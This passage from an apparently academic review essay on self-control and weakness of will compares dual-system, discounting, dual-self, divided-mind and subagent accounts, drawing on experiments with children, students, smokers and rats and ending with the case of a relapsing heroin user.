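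Metcalfe and Mischel call their two systems a metaphor, and they worked out their "predictions" years after the results were known. A single-system theory could explain the same waiting times by supposing that looking at a marshmallow makes it more attractive to a child.

The experiments became famous because waiting times seemed to predict how children would do later in life, including on college entrance tests. Later work has weakened that claim. In a 2018 study of about 900 children, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan found that the link between waiting at around four and achievement at fifteen was half as strong as in the original studies. It shrank by two thirds when they controlled for family background, early abilities and home environment. Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed children from the same study to the age of 26 and found in 2024 that waiting time did not reliably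 predict how they were doing as adults. Both studies compare different children, so they do not test whether hiding a marshmallow helps a given child to wait, which is what matters for the hot and cold theory.

### Visceral factors

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, gives a more exact account of the heat. He calls hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug craving "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants particular things. People handle weak ones sensibly, as when someone who is a little sleepy leaves work early. Very strong ones leave no decision to make, since nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. The struggles that interest philosophers lie between these extremes, as when someone puts the alarm clock across the room because he expects to be tempted to stay in bed.

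Loewenstein writes the value of a good as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount, a is the level of the relevant visceral factor and t is the delay. Suppose a moderately hungry woman is indifferent between a small meal now and a larger one later. If her hunger increases equally at both times, she will prefer the small meal. Her impatience therefore depends on her hunger as well as on the delay. Loewenstein expects hunger to make people more impatient for food but not for money, unless the money can buy food.

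He adds that people underestimate how strongly a visceral state will move them later, even if they have been in it before. His best example is a study in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority preferred to do without it, but most of them changed their minds after labour began. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so not knowing how much labour hurts is unlikely to explain the change. Former addicts make a similar mistake when they believe they can use a little of the drug without relapsing.

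None of the women changed her mind before labour started, and Loewenstein takes this as evidence against hyperbolic discounting, which should have produced at least a few early reversals. This is not decisive, because a steep enough hyperbola would place the reversal very close to the event. His example of biscuit shops that blow the smell of baking into a shopping mall is better, because the smell makes people want biscuits without making the biscuits available any sooner.

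Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, replies with cases that don't seem to involve arousal. People put off dull paperwork, and they buy houses against their better judgement over several weeks, which is too long for excitement to last. In one kind of experiment, people chose $50 in one year over $100 in three years, but often switched to the $100 when both dates were moved three years later. Money a year away is unlikely to set off a craving. Ainslie also suspects that arousal often results from giving in, as when someone finds a loophole in his resolution and only then begins to feel thirsty.

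### The planner, the doer and present bias

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1977) compared a person to an organisation. It borrowed from agency theory, which economists use for cases such as an owner who cannot fully control a manager. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model with two systems, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted it among the achievements for which Thaler won the economics prize.

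In the model each period t has its own doer, whose utility Z_t(c_t) depends only on c_t, what the person consumes in that period. The planner's utility is

V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T).

The planner consumes nothing and cares about all the doers, whereas a doer with access to a lifetime's income would spend it immediately. Offered 50 now or 100 in 1.2 days, today's doer takes the 50 because the 100 will go to a later doer. The planner can restrict the doer's options, for instance with a pension plan that deducts contributions before wages are paid. It can also change what the doer enjoys, for instance by making overspending feel shameful.

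The economist David Laibson later popularised a formula that needs no planner. He adapted it from a model of how one generation provides for the next. A reward A that is available now is worth A, and one at any delay D is worth

β × A × δ^D,

where β and δ are both between 0 and 1. The δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β is a penalty for not being immediate. This is present bias in its simplest form, since the penalty is the same for tomorrow as for next year.

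If β is 0.45 and δ is 0.99 a day, the 100 in 1.2 days is worth 0.45 × 100 × 0.99^1.2, or 44.46, so the person takes the 50. Five days earlier, the 50 was worth 21.40 and the 100 42.28, so he would have chosen to wait. Like the hyperbola, the formula produces a reversal without any new information. Some researchers have identified β with a hot system, partly because of disputed brain scans, but the formula describes one person with one way of valuing things.

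### Can present bias support willpower?

Ainslie's account of willpower depends on bundling, in which a person chooses between whole series of rewards. He objects that beta-delta curves can hardly produce bundling. His example has four rewards of 10, spaced ten time units apart, with both kinds of curve set so that the first reward is worth 1 from ten units away. With hyperbolic discounting, the four rewards are worth 2.15 together, and ten would be worth 3.08. With exponential discounting, which requires a δ of 0.794, later rewards add almost nothing to what is at stake today, since four are worth 1.111 and no number of further rewards brings the total to 1.2.

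This is not true in general. Suppose the person with a β of 0.45 and a δ of 0.99 will face the choice between 50 and 100 again in five days. If he settles both choices now, two small rewards are worth 50 + 21.40 = 71.4 to him, and two large ones are worth 44.46 + 42.28 = 86.7. He now prefers the large rewards, and by a much wider margin than the hyperbolic discounter, for whom the totals were 58.3 and 59.3. Bundling works here because only the first 50 is immediate, and the 100 is worth more on every later occasion.

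Ainslie does allow for such cases, but only if the person already discounts the future gently, as a δ of 0.99 a day implies. If δ falls to 0.794 a day while β stays at 0.45, the two small rewards are worth 57.1 and the two large ones 44.9. Lengthening the series doesn't help, because the large reward falls short by 15.9 today and all later choices add at most 5.4 in total in its favour. Bundling can still succeed with this steeper discounting if β is higher. With a β of 0.6, it just succeeds, as the small rewards are worth 59.5 and the large ones 59.9.

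The objection is still right that the effect of bundling is limited under beta-delta discounting but not under hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic values shrink so slowly at long delays that a long enough series will make any hyperbolic discounter prefer the larger rewards, while a beta-delta discounter may remain impatient even over an endless series. Ainslie also argues that people are born with steep discount curves and have to learn patience, so a theory that starts with a δ close to 1 assumes part of what it should explain. This is a reasonable criticism of beta-delta discounting as a theory of how willpower develops, but the formula could still describe adults well.

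Beta-delta discounters face the same loophole as hyperbolic ones. Taking the 50 today and the 100 next time is worth 92.3, more than either consistent plan. To wait today, they need some reason to think that today's choice will affect the next one, though a smaller effect is enough in this example. Waiting today loses 5.54 in discounted value, and choosing the large reward over the small one next time would add 20.88. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it makes patience next time at least 27 percentage points more likely, compared with 82 for the hyperbolic discounter.

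Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain why a lapse becomes a precedent. In their theory, people remember imperfectly what they felt and wanted in the past, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. The result is much like Ainslie's, even though the theory starts from beta-delta preferences.

### Paying for restraint

A planner who relies on removing temptations has no answer to one that is already on the table. In a model that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 2006, a long-run self can restrain a succession of short-run selves directly, but it has to pay. In the simplest version, the cost of choosing an option is

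γ × (the most utility available now − the utility that the option gives now),

where γ measures how hard restraint is. The long-run self maximises the discounted sum of present and future utility, minus these costs.

Suppose the rewards are amounts of utility and the long-run self discounts by 0.99 a day. Waiting for the 100 means forgoing 50 now, so waiting is worth 98.8 − 50γ. The person waits if γ is below about 0.98. At a γ of 0.6 he waits, but the effort reduces his utility by 30, and he would give up as much as that to have someone take the 50 away. The model explains why a guest who always refuses dessert might still ask the waiter not to bring the trolley. In the plain beta-delta model, someone who was going to refuse anyway gains nothing by having the temptation removed.

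Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, credits Fudenberg and Levine with a single explanation for present bias, the effect of mental distraction on choice, and a puzzle about risk. The puzzle is that people turn down small gambles with good odds, yet equal caution about large ones would lead them to refuse bets that almost anyone would take. In Fudenberg and Levine's account, the long-run self limits spending by limiting the cash in hand. People therefore judge a small gamble against the money in their pockets and a large one against their whole wealth.

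Ainslie objects that such a cost does not match the effort people feel. Close decisions are more tiring than easy ones, and smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report little effort in abstaining, although the cigarette they forgo is the same as on any other day. The model could allow γ to change with the day of the week, but that change would itself need explaining. Ainslie also finds it unclear what stops the short-run self from taking over.

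### Arousal, cake and hunger

If a cold system has limited resources, keeping it busy should weaken self-control. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested this in 1999 by asking students to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the food in front of them, 63% of those holding seven digits in mind chose cake, compared with 41% of those holding two. The number of digits mattered much less when students chose from photographs, which fits Mischel's finding about imagined pictures.

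Fudenberg and Levine can say that memorising digits raises γ. But the busy students may just have thought less about calories. If so, some of them were not acting against any judgement. Embrey draws a similar distinction between people who discount future consequences heavily and people who sometimes act without considering them. Only the first group could be akratic, and we cannot tell the two groups apart from the share of students who took cake.

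Experiments on sexual arousal come closer to Loewenstein's theory. In 2006 Dan Ariely and Loewenstein had male students answer questions about sex while aroused, and compared their replies with answers given in an ordinary state. Asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history, students gave an average answer of 88 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the ordinary state and 69 in the aroused one. The students were predicting their behaviour rather than choosing, but the gap suggests that people in a cold state misjudge what they will want in a hot one.

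In *Effect of emotional arousal on inter-temporal decision-making*, Sohn, Kim and colleagues (2015) showed 20 young men erotic pictures, pictures of mutilated bodies or scrambled images. After each showing, the men chose between 10,000 won (about $9) now and a larger sum after 7 to 180 days. They were less patient after both kinds of arousing picture. Their average k, the impatience term in the hyperbolic discounting formula, was 0.0036 after the scrambled images and between 0.0045 and 0.0051 after the arousing pictures. At a delay of 90 days, this difference lowers the present value of a sum from about 76% of its face value to about 70%. In a study from Knauth's dissertation (2023), emotional pictures before each choice increased bodily arousal but not discounting.

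Even the positive result fits Loewenstein's theory imperfectly, since on that theory a picture of a wounded body shouldn't make anyone impatient for money. The result fits better with a general hot system that takes over regardless of what the choice is about.

Deprivation is a more demanding test, because hunger and withdrawal are the standard examples of visceral states. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, calculated 54 effect sizes from 23 studies. The effects ranged from −1.98 to 1.81 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with positive values meaning that deprivation made subjects less patient.

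In one study, 50 students chose between hypothetical rewards after eating and again after a ten-hour fast. Fasting made them much less patient for food (g = 1.73) and less patient for money (g = 0.84) and music downloads (g = 0.83). The larger effect on food supports Loewenstein's account, but he would not have expected a substantial effect on music. Pigeons, by contrast, discounted food no differently when they were hungrier, and thirsty rats were slightly *more* patient for water. Most of the animal experiments were small.

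The findings on nicotine are more consistent and less favourable to the theory. Only 4 of 11 human studies concluded that going without cigarettes increased discounting, and no experiment in which smokers could receive real money found a change. The smokers did report stronger cravings, so the deprivation had worked. Downey and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably small at most. Losing sleep also made almost no difference, with effects between −0.21 and 0.07.

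The studies of opioid withdrawal found large effects, from 0.42 to 1.72, but their participants only imagined being in withdrawal. Such large effects are hard to explain on a theory that people underestimate their future cravings, though the participants may have answered as they thought an addict should.

These experiments may partly be measuring the wrong thing because, as Downey and colleagues point out, deprivation can make a reward more valuable without changing how its value falls with delay. A smoker in withdrawal may want a cigarette far more and still be as patient as ever about money. For Loewenstein's account to hold, hunger must raise the value of food now by more than it raises the value of food later. The pigeons, which chose between amounts of food, showed no such shift.

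### Feeling against judgement

Loewenstein and Carbone (2024) argue in *Self-control ≠ temporal discounting* that self-control problems should be understood as conflicts between affect and deliberation about what it would be best to do, rather than in terms of the contrast between now and later. Affect includes emotions, bodily states and other feelings that motivate people. It can both create the need for self-control and undermine it, and good self-regulation often consists of avoiding or managing the triggers of affect.

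Some failures seem to have little to do with impatience. A man with a grudge may spend ten years and most of his savings on a lawsuit he considers pointless. A woman may be too anxious about money to take a holiday she thinks she should take. She fails by choosing the larger, later reward, which would count as self-control in the standard choice experiment.

A defender of discounting can answer that each letter to the lawyer brings the man some immediate satisfaction and that not booking the holiday brings the woman immediate relief, so both give in to a small reward that comes soon. But almost any choice brings some immediate feeling, so this answer makes the theory very hard to test. Loewenstein and Carbone have a similar problem if boredom and mild reluctance count as affect, since they could then explain any lapse, including procrastination, by finding a feeling behind it. Ainslie complains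 that researchers have already treated money and Amazon vouchers as visceral rewards. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to measure people's feelings before they chose and vary those feelings independently of the delay.

Bratman's drinker Sam judges that he should stop and at the same moment wants to go on. A model with separate processes for affect and deliberation describes people like Sam more easily than beta-delta discounting does, because it can represent both the judgment and the desire. Beta-delta discounting gives him only one current ranking, in which the next glass comes first.

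### Is the cold system an agent?

Thaler and Shefrin's planner counts as a subagent only because they define it as having its own objective and working against the doers. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run selves are passive, so the long-run self has no opponent who plans. Their model could equally describe one person who dislikes exercising self-control, which is the kind of person Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer assume.

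Metcalfe and Mischel call their cold system strategic and sensitive to goals, which makes it sound more like an agent, but it is unclear where its goals would come from. The child wants two marshmallows because they taste good, and the feeling of that taste belongs to the hot system. A system with no emotion of its own has no evident reason to prefer two marshmallows to one. In *The role of anticipated emotions in self-control*, Kruschwitz, Goschke and colleagues tested whether self-control relies partly on emotions about future consequences. If it does, the motive for waiting is also a feeling, and the cold system's contribution is to bring the future to mind.

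People also plan how to give in to temptation. A smoker works out where his wife has hidden the cigarettes, and someone having an affair may have to plan it weeks ahead. Ainslie notes that the same interest can be a planner in one conflict and a doer in another. A wish for revenge is the doer when it threatens a person's long-term friendships, and the planner when it holds back the urge to strike too early. This switch would be impossible if the planner and the doer had fixed abilities, but any motive can draw on a capacity for planning, just as it can draw on memory.

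*The skill of self-control* likewise treats self-control as something a whole agent does when a temptation conflicts with an intention or judgement. The children in Mischel's experiments covered their eyes, sang, made up games with their hands and feet, and in one case fell asleep. No opposing part of the child responded to these strategies. On Metcalfe and Mischel's account none could have, because a hot spot only triggers a response and cannot work out a way around them.

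## Many parts acting at once

Sally is on a diet, but when the dessert cart reaches her table she wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else. Most people would say she can still refuse it by using willpower. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, explains why this is puzzling. If she wants the pie most, no stronger desire could move her to resist it. If she wants to stay on her diet more than she wants the pie, she will refuse it without needing willpower.

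The dilemma depends on the first of Davidson's three claims, that people who act intentionally do whatever they most want among the things they feel free to do. Sally faces it because she has to resist a desire that is already at full strength. Someone who precommits by keeping cake out of the house doesn't face it, because he acts while he still prefers his diet.

*The Willpower Paradox* (Goschke and Job, 2023) traces the puzzle to three common assumptions: that people recruit self-control intentionally, that a person is a single agent, and that self-control overrides the desire that is currently strongest. If all three were true, Sally would have to want most to eat the pie and also want most to stop herself, so at least one must be false. If the second is false, she is divided at a single moment, not just between today and tomorrow.

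### Accounts that keep the agent whole

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith drop the assumption that self-control is intentional. They discuss Frog and Toad, two characters in a children's book who cannot stop eating cookies. Both care more about their health than about pleasure, but the sight and smell of the cookies make them want another more than they want to stop. Then they find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs, and the desire fades. This thought comes from habit or temperament rather than a deliberate effort, so no desire has to produce it.

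Sripada objects that using willpower feels like doing something. He also cites several dozen brain-imaging experiments in which people learned to reinterpret upsetting pictures or view them with detachment. Before each picture, a cue signalled whether they should do this or simply look. When they regulated their feelings, greater activity in a prefrontal network accompanied less activity in regions involved in emotion and lower ratings of distress. They could hardly have followed the cues if helpful thoughts only ever came to them involuntarily. The experiments show that people can regulate their feelings on purpose, but they don't show that people can do it against their strongest desire, since the participants presumably had no strong wish to stay upset.

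Even so, some of the process may be unintended. The philosopher Polaris Koi argues in *Attention and self-control* that self-control always depends partly on detecting a conflict, which happens from the bottom up. Sally has to notice that the pie conflicts with her diet before she can do anything about it.

Alfred Mele thinks that a single agent can control himself on purpose. His example is Ian, who is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting the shed. Ian's desire to watch is stronger than his desire to paint, and he cannot do both. But he can tell himself to get up while he watches, so his desire to give the command competes only with his desire to keep quiet. He gives the command, and it gets him out of his chair.

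Mele argues that the strength of a desire does not always carry over to the means of satisfying it. This answers the objection that if Ian wants above all to watch golf, he should also want to avoid saying anything that might make him stop. Ian's attention is on the golf, not on the benefits of keeping quiet. When he thinks of giving himself the command, he may picture his wife's surprise at the painted shed, and that is enough to make him speak.

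Sripada doubts that this covers the hardest cases. In one example, Mike, who has been terrified of dogs since one bit him as a child, is at his boss's house when a large Labrador starts pawing at his legs. He wants to run more than anything else, but he stays on the sofa for several minutes until his boss takes the dog away. Ian's command changes what Ian wants most, whereas Mike's desire to run supposedly stays the strongest throughout.

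Exposure therapy seems to provide real examples. Sripada describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the office could only be reached by a glass elevator. In hour-long sessions, his therapist keeps his distress at about 70 to 80 on a scale of 100 and tells him not to calm himself down. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building. Paul is clearly acting against intense fear, but he may not be acting against his strongest desire. The scale measures how bad he feels, not how strongly each of his desires moves him. A defender of the undivided agent can say that Paul wanted to be rid of the phobia even more than he wanted to get away from the edge. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure a desire's strength independently of what the person ends up doing.

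### Sripada's divided mind

Sripada's own solution is to give up the assumption of a single agent. He divides motivation into a deliberative system, which weighs reasons and reaches a judgement about what to do, and an emotional system, which includes fear, hunger and craving. Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower. Sally's craving may be strong enough to defeat her efforts, but it does not influence whether she makes them. For her to make them, her desire to stay on the diet only has to be stronger than the other motives within the deliberative system, such as her wish to avoid a struggle.

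This allows a weaker desire to defeat a stronger one. Sripada compares it to operating a forklift. The driver's desire to raise a heavy load makes him press a button, but the machine does the lifting. Similarly, Sally's desire to keep to her diet sets off mechanisms that suppress her craving. Suppose she resists the pie on Monday, and on Tuesday someone slips her a pill that weakens those mechanisms. Her desires are just as strong, but this time she eats the pie. Sripada concludes that the mechanisms' power is not part of the desire's strength.

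Sripada argues that Sally herself resists the pie even if only one part of her does, because every action draws on only some of a person's motives. When a callous man forgets his wife's birthday, the immediate cause is a failure in his memory, but people still blame the man because the lapse reflects what he cares about. Sally's resistance likewise reflects what she cares about.

Sripada also argues that his theory explains why willpower works in only one direction. People use it to resist cake, but nobody needs it to make himself eat cake despite a stubborn desire to diet. If willpower could serve any desire, as Mele's account seems to allow, people should sometimes need it for that too.

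### Self-control without a ranking

People do sometimes seem to use self-control to act against their better judgment. Mele describes Bruce, a youth who joins a break-in because of peer pressure, although he judges that he shouldn't. Once inside the house, he is frightened and has to control himself to go through with it. Kennett mentions that an alcoholic may need self-control to keep drinking. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, treats such cases as ordinary. On this account, self-control is whatever brings behaviour into line with an intention despite a competing motive, even if the person doesn't think the intention is a good one.

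The person also need not have ranked the options. Joanna's husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays, and she wants to yell at him. She thinks yelling would be bad because it would hurt him, but she also thinks he deserves it. She holds back with an effort and remains unsure whether she was right to. Decision theorists would call her preferences incomplete, because she has no ranking of the two options for her choice to follow. Her case is awkward for the view that people are unified maximizers, but it is not evidence that she has parts, since a single agent can also fail to make up her mind.

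Mele would say that Bruce acts on one of his judgements, because he also thinks it better to show some nerve than to run away. Koi replies that with enough imagination one can redescribe any case this way. A dieter who refuses cake could equally be described as someone who really values the cake and is giving in to social pressure to be thin.

If Koi is right, Sripada has to make willpower depend less on good judgement. He could say that Bruce's deliberative system controls his fear once he has settled on a plan, even a bad one. Koi's account is compatible with many views of how self-control works, including those that divide the mind, so it doesn't resolve Sally's puzzle. Joanna's intention to keep quiet still has to overcome an impulse that may be stronger.

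### Many small acts of control

Sripada (2020), in *The atoms of self-control*, looks more closely at the struggle itself, starting from laboratory tasks in which people have to override a spontaneous response. In one, a cross on a screen moves left or right and people must look the opposite way. Even after hundreds of trials, they feel a pull to look towards the cross and have to override it each time. Sripada calls such a pull a response pulse. It typically lasts a fraction of a second, arises regardless of the person's goals, and produces its response unless something intervenes.

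On this view, a craving affects behaviour largely through a long stream of these pulses. Sally's eyes go to the pie, she remembers how the last one tasted, and her hand starts to move. Self-control is a skilled sequence of acts such as looking away, pushing the memory out of her mind and stopping her hand, and she never confronts the craving as a whole.

This helps explain how Mike can stay on the sofa for several minutes, since he has to win a long series of brief contests rather than one big one. It also suggests why someone can resist all evening and then give in during a moment of inattention. It doesn't explain why Sally keeps making the effort when she wants the pie more, so Sripada still needs his earlier theory or something like it.

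### Davidson's partition

Thinking about failures of self-control led Davidson to the idea of a divided mind. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* he gives the example of staying up late to argue about politics with a friend, although he knows he won't change the friend's mind and doesn't enjoy the quarrel. His desire to set his friend straight gives him a reason to continue, but he judges that he has better reasons to stop. The desire explains why he finds arguing attractive. Something must also make him ignore his principle that he should act on his best overall judgement. If the same desire causes him to ignore it, the desire is not a reason for doing so, because wanting to correct a friend is not an argument against the principle.

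In his 1982 essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson argued that irrationality requires a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes. Such causes are common between two people. The owner of one of Loewenstein's biscuit shops wants money, so he spreads the smell of baking, which makes shoppers want biscuits without giving them a reason to. Davidson concluded that something similar can happen within one person only if the mind has parts, each reasonably coherent, and one part can affect another without giving it a reason. He thought the same was true of self-improvement. A man who tries to become less irritable has reasons for doing so, but they come from outside the habits he is trying to change.

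According to Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, the philosopher John Heil objected that this picture is implausible once someone spells out the metaphor, and that other models can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen defends Davidson against both objections, but Mele's account of Ian supports the second. It shows, without dividing the mind, how a vivid image can strengthen a desire without providing a better reason to act on it. Davidson also draws the boundary between parts wherever a mental cause fails to be a reason. His parts would be more convincing if scientists could identify them in some other way.

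### Planning and habit

The devaluation test, from research on animal learning, offers such a way. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two old theories of why a trained rat presses a lever. According to Edward Tolman, the rat expects a particular outcome, so it should press less if it no longer wants the food or if pressing no longer produces it. According to Edward Thorndike, rewards simply strengthen a response to a situation, so neither change should affect how much the rat presses until it has had time to relearn.

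Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), proposed that the brain uses both methods. A planning controller works through a tree of consequences, in which pressing the lever delivers a pellet and going to the food tray then lets the rat eat it. A habit controller stores only one number for each action, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. If the rat fills up on pellets, the planner can immediately work out that pressing is now pointless. The stored number contains no information about pellets, so it stays high until the rat presses again and is disappointed. Experimenters therefore deliver no food during the test, so that the rat cannot learn the new value of pressing by eating the pellets.

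In such tests, rats with moderate training press less after the food loses its value, but rats with extensive training on one lever keep pressing. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, become insensitive to it even after moderate training. Evidently, each controller can produce the behaviour without the other.

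When the planner and the stored values give different estimates for an action, Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses the one with less uncertainty. The planner makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact immediately changes its estimates for the whole tree, but every step of the search adds some error. Stored values improve slowly but avoid this error because they require no search. Suppose that after long training the stored values have an uncertainty of 0.020, while the planner starts with 0.010 and adds 0.007 for each step. Going to the food tray is one step from the reward, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.017 and the brain uses its estimate. Pressing the lever is two steps away, which raises the planner's uncertainty to 0.024, so the brain uses the stored value and the action is habitual.

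A well-trained rat that is full should therefore keep pressing the lever but show less interest in the tray where the food would arrive. The experiments suggest this, and it would be close to ideal evidence for several valuations. But Daw and colleagues call the evidence about the tray less persuasive. They took their figures for the lever and the tray from different experiments, and the effect for the tray was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats, some with brain lesions.

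### Haas's denial

Julia Haas proposes three systems, these two controllers and a hardwired one. In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, she criticises Sripada for not saying what resolves conflicts between his two systems. Without a rule, Sally might decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it, and try to do both. Haas's rule gives control to the system likely to be most accurate, but she argues that this makes it impossible to resist one's strongest desire. Once one system has control, the others are inactive, and Sally does whatever that system assigns the highest value.

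Haas's argument depends heavily on what counts as a strongest desire. She takes it to be whatever the winning system values most, so nobody could resist it except by accident. Sripada used the term for Mike's urge to run, which Haas would call a very strong desire of a losing system. She accepts that people can control very strong desires, especially if they understand how their minds work. For example, someone who always buys cigarettes on the way home could take an unfamiliar route, where the deliberative system is more likely to be in control.

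The rule that Daw and colleagues propose also doesn't require one system to shut down completely, because it selects between estimates separately for each action. Habit can therefore control the lever while planning controls the tray. But the rule fits the hardwired system poorly. Haas says hardwired responses tend to persist even when they do harm, so if accuracy decided which system takes control, the brain would have to greatly overestimate the accuracy of its reflexes.

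### Wanting without liking

The planner and the habit controller both estimate how much reward an action will bring. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that an animal can also be drawn more strongly to a reward without enjoying it more. He measures enjoyment by the animal's facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

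In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths they showed as much pleasure as before. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine, into a region of rats' brains called the nucleus accumbens. A signal associated with sugar then made the rats work much harder to get sugar, but they seemed to like its taste no better.

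Berridge calls the pull that depends on dopamine "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from an ordinary desire for something a person expects to be good. He and Robinson think repeated drug use makes the dopamine system behind this pull oversensitive in some people. Needles, streets or friends associated with the drug then trigger intense "wanting", even though the pleasure of taking it may have stayed the same or declined.

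### Minsky's agencies and Sotala's subagents

People also pursue many goals that reflexes and drugs don't explain, and some writers assign these goals to separate parts of the mind. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a large number of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, he is getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagines that a rival called Professor Challenger is about to solve it. This makes him angry, and the anger keeps him awake. Minsky says the agency for work has used anger to hold off sleep, which it could not do directly.

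In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala applies a similar idea to akrasia. Drawing on research into the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions, he suggests that different systems send in "bids" for or against an action and that a strong bid suppresses its competitors. Suppose someone habitually checks his phone when bored, but decides that letting his mind wander would be better. Boredom still triggers a bid to check the phone, and that bid often wins. If he notices the impulse in time, his planning system can bid for something else. Eventually the new habit may be rewarded enough to win without the planning system's help.

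Sotala also describes "protectors", which people develop to keep something painful from happening again. As a child, Eric learned that it was unsafe to disagree with anyone, so as an adult he says yes to every request. This leaves him no time for himself, so he starts avoiding people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. Sotala concludes that akrasia is a disagreement among subagents about what to do.

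This could explain why some people cannot change a habit they sincerely think is bad, but Eric's case only illustrates the idea and doesn't test it. Sotala also says the brain gives bids more weight when more is at stake, so the whole process roughly calculates expected utility. That brings his model close to a single valuation with many inputs, which is how the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain works. A reader suggested that what look like subagents are just one general process acting on conflicting goals and beliefs. Sotala found this plausible and said he did not know how to test the difference.

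Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* describes much larger parts. Someone may have a "work self" that puts career first and a "family self" that puts home life first, and the two may agree on leaving for work at 9 as a fair compromise. If the family self is in charge one morning, the person may think "I should leave at 9, but the part of me in control has most reason to leave at 10", and stay until 10. Sebo regards this as akrasia, though not necessarily as irrational. The person holds both judgements at once, but the two selves mostly take turns being in control, so they resemble Ainslie's successive selves more than Sripada's competing systems.

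### A drug that no longer gives pleasure

Imagine a man who has injected heroin for ten years and no longer enjoys it. He has been through withdrawal in a clinic and judges that he should never use it again. A week after coming home, he passes the station where he used to meet his dealer, and by evening he has taken heroin.

A hardwired response could explain the first few seconds, when the sight of the station holds his gaze and he starts walking towards it. Habit could explain why he then turns down the usual side street, because the stored value of doing so may date from years when the drug was pleasant. But the rats kept pressing in a test without food, whereas this man has had hundreds of disappointing injections, which should have lowered the stored value. Perhaps heroin keeps the habit strong by raising dopamine, however little he enjoys it. Even so, a habit would not help him if the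 dealer had moved, because he would have to do things that aren't routine, such as making phone calls, borrowing money and inventing a story for his sister.

Berridge's theory explains these efforts better. The station makes the man want heroin even though he expects no pleasure from it, and he uses his ordinary ability to plan to get some. The same ability lets him foresee that he will regret it.

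Whether he is akratic depends on what happens in between. If he walks to the dealer while thinking about something else, he has made a slip. If he still judges that he should go home but chooses to make the call, he is akratic. *The Addict in Us all* treats choosing as a separate stage between judging and acting, so self-control can fail at that stage while the judgement stays intact. Neil Levy would expect the judgement itself to change. According to The Brains Blog, he modelled his account of weakness of will on the disturbance of the dopamine system in addiction. On that account, by the time the man picks up the phone, he may have persuaded himself that one more injection won't matter.

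Sotala's account of protectors suggests that heroin may instead keep a painful memory away, which would explain why the man takes it without enjoying it. If so, he should use it mostly when the memory troubles him, and treating the memory should reduce his craving. If the station has the same effect on good days and bad ones, wanting is the better explanation.

### Are the parts little people?

A model that describes the man's craving as a little person inside him who wants heroin and outwits the rest of him must also explain how that little person thinks and chooses, and whether it ever acts against its own better judgement. If it can, the model still has to explain akrasia in the little person.

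Minsky avoids this problem by building the mind from parts much simpler than the whole. The habit controller in the model of Daw and colleagues also avoids it, because it consists of stored numbers and a rule for updating them. Sripada's deliberative system does less well. It weighs reasons, reaches an overall judgement and decides to use willpower, which is most of what Sally does when she refuses the pie. In his later theory, Sripada breaks the act of control into simple steps but says much less about what directs them. He compares self-control to driving a chariot and says that philosophers have studied the driver and the horses but neglected the reins, which are the subject of this later theory.

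To be a subagent, a part must not only be simple enough to explain something but also have its own objective and keep pursuing it when other parts get in its way. The habit controller has no such objective, so it will not look for another way to get pellets if someone removes the lever. The planner will, but it serves whatever goals the animal has at the time. Wanting gives the heroin user a goal but cannot make a plan. A simulated learner with a separate module for each bodily need comes closer to having subagents, because each module has its own objective.

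When the man wants heroin and plans how to get it, his craving may look like an agent for an evening. He might switch off his phone so that his sister cannot talk him out of going, but he could do that as a whole person who wants heroin, like the smoker on his country drives. To count as an agent, the craving would have to work against his plans on days when he doesn't feel it and sincerely intends to stay clean. For example, it might supply an innocent reason to walk past the station as soon as his sister offers to drive him. As with Ainslie's interests, this would count as evidence of an agent only if her precaution were new to him, so that he could not have learned the excuse by trial and error.

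## One agent with one scale of value

A rival family of theories holds that each person is a single agent, even if a craving can seem like a second person inside him. On these theories, a man deciding whether to take heroin compares it with his sister's good opinion on a single scale and does whatever ranks highest at that moment. The theories then have to explain why choosing can feel like a fight, and why anyone would pay to have an option taken away.

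### Self-control as ordinary choice

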